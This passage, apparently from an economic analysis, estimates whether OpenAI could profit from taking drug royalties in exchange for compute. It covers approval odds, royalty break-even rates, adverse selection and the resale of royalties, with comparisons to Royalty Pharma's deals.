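| Sales start five years sooner and still end in year 20 | $9.4 million | 4,800 | 480 |
| 7% royalty | $16.6 million | 2,700 | 270 |
| Sales of $20 billion a year | $95 million | 475 | 47 |
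| 50% chance of approval and 10% royalty | $118 million | 380 | 190 |
| 50% chance, 10% royalty, $20 billion a year, in years 6 to 15 | $3.8 billion | 12 | 6 |

As the last column shows, these numbers are far from anything the drug industry does. Roland reports that 79 new drugs reached patients worldwide in 2025. In the base case, OpenAI would need 950 approvals from the programs it signed in one year, and about as many from the next year's if it burned as much cash again. The 18 companies in Schuhmacher and colleagues' study, including Pfizer, Roche and Novartis, tested 2,092 drugs in people over 17 years and won 274 approvals.

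Even the case with a 50% chance and a 10% royalty needs 190 approvals, more than twice the number of new drugs the world produced last year. A 50% chance of approval is also very high for a program that hasn't entered trials. By Norstella's figures, a drug has about that chance (51%) once it has passed phase 2, so AI would have to remove nearly all the risk from the first two phases. A 10% royalty is more plausible, since companies that design a molecule for a partner have won that much, but they do far more of the work than OpenAI would.

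Each year cut from development raises the value of the royalty by only 10%, or somewhat more if the patent's expiry date stays the same and the seller gets an extra year of sales. The industry hasn't been getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 before rising to 10 in 2025. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. Much of the delay falls between trials, while companies decide whether to go on and prepare the next study. AI could help with that, but saving five years would mean cutting the total development time in half.

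Larger sales make a much bigger difference. The $20 billion case is modeled on Humira, AbbVie's drug for arthritis and other immune diseases, which had nearly $200 billion in sales from 2002 to 2023, according to Schuhmacher and colleagues. The table compresses that total into ten years. AbbVie had the best-selling drug despite having the lowest approval rate of the 18 companies, so a royalty holder may do better by finding one drug with enormous sales than by improving its average odds of approval.

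But nobody can plan on 47 drugs that sell as well as Humira. It is more realistic to include such drugs by letting them raise the average. Suppose that 99 of every 100 approved drugs sell $500 million a year and the hundredth sells $20 billion. The average is then $695 million, so the base case's $1 billion already more than allows for an occasional drug that large. A 2% royalty on the $20 billion drug would bring in $400 million a year, or about three days of OpenAI's cash burn.

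### When free compute pays for itself

OpenAI comes out ahead on a single deal if the compute it gives away costs less than the royalty's expected present value, which is $4.7 million in the base case. The royalty doesn't have to cover the whole computing bill.

By the same rule, the royalty rate OpenAI would need for a larger contribution is the cost of the compute divided by the product of the probability of approval and the discounted sales. In the base case, that is 2.1% for $5 million of compute and 21% for $50 million. A 21% royalty would take most of the profit on a drug that earns 25 cents on each dollar of sales.

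This is a serious problem for Altman's version of the proposal, in which OpenAI would spend billions on curing one disease. To recover $1 billion in the base case, OpenAI would need a royalty of 422%. Even if approval were certain, it would need 42%. The investment makes sense only if a successful drug would sell as well as Humira and its chance of approval is far better than usual. With sales of $20 billion a year and a 50% chance of approval, a 4.2% royalty would be enough. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might sell that much, but a cure for a rare disease probably wouldn't.

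The cost in this rule is what OpenAI gives up, which can be very different from the list price. Suppose a drug company wants compute with a list price of $10 million. If OpenAI's data centers are full, OpenAI gives up $10 million in sales to do the work, which is more than a royalty worth $4.7 million. If some chips would otherwise sit idle, the extra cost is mostly electricity, because OpenAI has already paid for the chips. If the extra cost is $2 million, OpenAI gains $2.7 million on average.

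OpenAI should be careful about treating idle capacity as free, though. A search that starts on idle chips this winter could still be running when demand recovers. OpenAI could also use the chips to train its own models. And if the drug company would have paid $6 million in cash after some bargaining, OpenAI gives up $6 million by taking a royalty instead, even with half its data centers empty. The case for treating the capacity as free is strongest when the customer could not have paid nearly that much, like the one Altman described.

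Using spare capacity does little to help royalties cover the computing bill. At a cost of $2 million per program, OpenAI would need about 16,400 programs to gain $45 billion and would have to spend $33 billion on them first.

Friar's version avoids the break-even problem because she didn't offer to give up usage charges. If a customer pays in full for its compute, any royalty is extra income for OpenAI. But the customer can count the royalty as an extra cost. A company that pays $5 million for compute and also promises 2% of sales is in effect paying about $9.7 million, nearly twice what a supplier without a royalty would charge.

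### Which companies would choose the royalty

The calculation so far leaves out drug companies' advantage in judging their own programs. The formula shows how much that advantage could cost OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI offers each of two companies $5 million of compute in exchange for either cash or a 2% royalty. Both companies expect base-case sales, but their drugs have different chances of approval.

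| | Company with a 20% chance | Company with a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Price in cash | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost of the royalty | $9.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Cheaper choice | Cash | Royalty |

If OpenAI can't tell the companies apart, it might assume the average chance of 12.5%, value each royalty at $5.9 million, and expect a small profit on compute that costs it $5 million. But only the weaker company agrees to the royalty, so OpenAI loses $2.6 million on it.

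Economists call this adverse selection, and raising the royalty rate doesn't fix it. At 4.2%, the weaker company's royalty would be worth $5 million, but then only companies with less than a 5% chance would prefer it to cash. As long as a company can pay either way and makes the same calculation as OpenAI, it will choose the royalty only when the royalty is worth less to OpenAI than the cash.

The problem is less severe for companies with little money. A good biotechnology company without $5 million to spend has to choose the royalty, so that choice is weak evidence about its odds. Companies may also discount the future more heavily than OpenAI does. A company with an 18% chance of approval that used a rate of 14.5%, the top of the range in Sertkaya and colleagues' paper, would value the royalty it owes at $4.8 million. OpenAI, at 10%, would value the same royalty at $8.5 million, so both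 would prefer the royalty to a $5 million cash payment. But OpenAI needs cash too, and if that led it to use a rate of 20%, it would value the royalty at only $2.4 million.

OpenAI could try to screen the programs. It would need to see the drug company's laboratory data and have its own scientists or paid outsiders judge them. Releasing the compute in stages would also help, as Royalty Pharma does with cash. In January 2026, Royalty Pharma agreed to provide $75 million toward a phase 2b study of a Teva drug for vitiligo, a skin condition, with an option to add $425 million for phase 3 after seeing the results (Royalty Pharma, 2026).

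OpenAI could instead take shares in the company. A company that is pessimistic about one program may have three good ones, and a shareholder benefits from all of them. But a company that is sure of its prospects won't want to sell its shares cheaply either, so equity only reduces the selection problem.

The same is true of mixed terms. Suppose OpenAI offers a choice between paying $5 million in cash and paying $2.5 million in cash plus a 1% royalty. The stronger company still pays all cash, because the mixed terms would cost it $7.2 million on average. The weaker company takes the mixed terms, which are worth $3.7 million to OpenAI, so OpenAI's loss falls from $2.6 million to $1.3 million.

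An investor can also mix a risky royalty with a safe one. *Royalty Pharma Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026) describes a $500 million agreement with the drug company Ionis that gave Royalty Pharma a stake in pelacarsen, an experimental drug, and steady royalties from Spinraza, which was already on sale. Pelacarsen has since failed its phase 3 trial. Royalty Pharma wanted the protection of Spinraza's royalties even though it specializes in judging drugs and had far more evidence than OpenAI would have before a molecule exists.

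OpenAI could remove most of the selection problem by making the drug company repay the cost of the compute if the drug failed. But that would be a loan, which a small company often can't repay after its drug fails. Investors rarely get such terms at an early stage. Covington found that investors' money was fully at risk in 91% of deals for drugs still in trials.

### Royalty Pharma as a measure of scale

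Royalty Pharma, founded in 1996 and now the largest buyer of drug royalties, shows how much a very successful royalty business can make. The company says it received $3.25 billion in 2025, including $3.13 billion in royalties, from a portfolio with more than 35 drugs on the market. Wilder reports that the company now expects between $3.5 billion and $3.55 billion for 2026, after raising its forecast three quarters in a row.

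At this year's average rate, OpenAI burns $3.55 billion in about four weeks. If it somehow built a royalty portfolio as good as the market leader's, the new income would be useful but only slightly larger than the $3 billion in annualized revenue from its ads.

OpenAI would also need much longer to build a royalty business. Royalty Pharma mostly buys royalties on drugs that are already on sale or in late trials, so it can start collecting soon after it pays. It spent $2.6 billion on new and existing deals in 2025, and it owes $8.8 billion. Its income also depends heavily on a few drugs. Vertex's cystic fibrosis medicines brought in $251 million in the last quarter of 2025, 29% of its royalties for that quarter. OpenAI would start by supplying compute instead of cash, for molecules that don't exist yet, and it could easily wait fifteen years without finding drugs as lucrative as Vertex's.

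### Selling a royalty for cash

OpenAI could sell the royalty to a company like Royalty Pharma instead of waiting until year 20 to collect everything. Royalty Pharma paid $885 million upfront for a royalty on Amgen's cancer drug Imdelltra and $310 million for one on Alnylam's Amvuttra (Royalty Pharma, 2025).

Wilder gives two more recent prices that show what a small royalty on an approved drug might fetch. Royalty Pharma paid $100 million for a royalty on Takeda's Mimrylo, a treatment for a blood disorder that won approval in August. It gets 1% of annual sales up to $1.5 billion and 0.75% above that, and may also receive up to $23 million in milestone payments. AstraZeneca's 3% royalty on Zoryve sold for the same upfront price, even though Zoryve already sells more than $500 million a year and its maker expects sales to peak at $2.3 billion or more. The royalty percentage alone is therefore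 a poor guide to the price, which also depends on how long the payments will last and how much buyers trust the forecasts.

The price for Mimrylo is close to what the formula gives. One percent of $1.5 billion a year for ten years, discounted at 10%, is worth $92 million at approval. On the same basis, OpenAI's 2% royalty on a drug with $1 billion of annual sales would be worth $123 million at approval.

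A buyer that wanted a higher return would pay less than that. At 15% a year, close to the 14.3% return on invested capital that Royalty Pharma reported for the year to September, it would pay about $100 million. OpenAI would give up $23 million by its own valuation, but it would get all the money ten years after signing the deal instead of receiving $20 million a year over the following decade. If OpenAI discounted future payments at 20% a year, it would value them at only $84 million and would gain by selling.

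Selling the royalty on the day of the original deal would bring in money when OpenAI needs it, but not much. A buyer that wanted a 15% annual return would offer $2.5 million for the royalty that OpenAI values at $4.7 million. OpenAI would also struggle to find a buyer for a royalty on a drug that doesn't exist yet.

OpenAI could take a middle course and sell the royalty after phase 2, when the drug has about a 51% chance of approval and is roughly three and a half years from receiving it. The royalty would then be worth about $45 million at a 10% discount rate, nearly ten times its value at the start, because most of the risk and more than half the wait would be over. A cautious buyer might still hold back part of the price. Royalty Pharma's *Press Releases* (2026) describes a July deal worth up to $425 million, with only $125 million upfront, for part of a royalty on cliramitug, an AstraZeneca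 drug.

Adverse selection would also return, but this time OpenAI would be the better-informed side. If it had helped with the research, it might know which programs were struggling, so a buyer would wonder why it was selling one royalty and keeping another. OpenAI could reassure buyers by selling the same fraction of every royalty it held, but it would then have to sell part of its best ones early.
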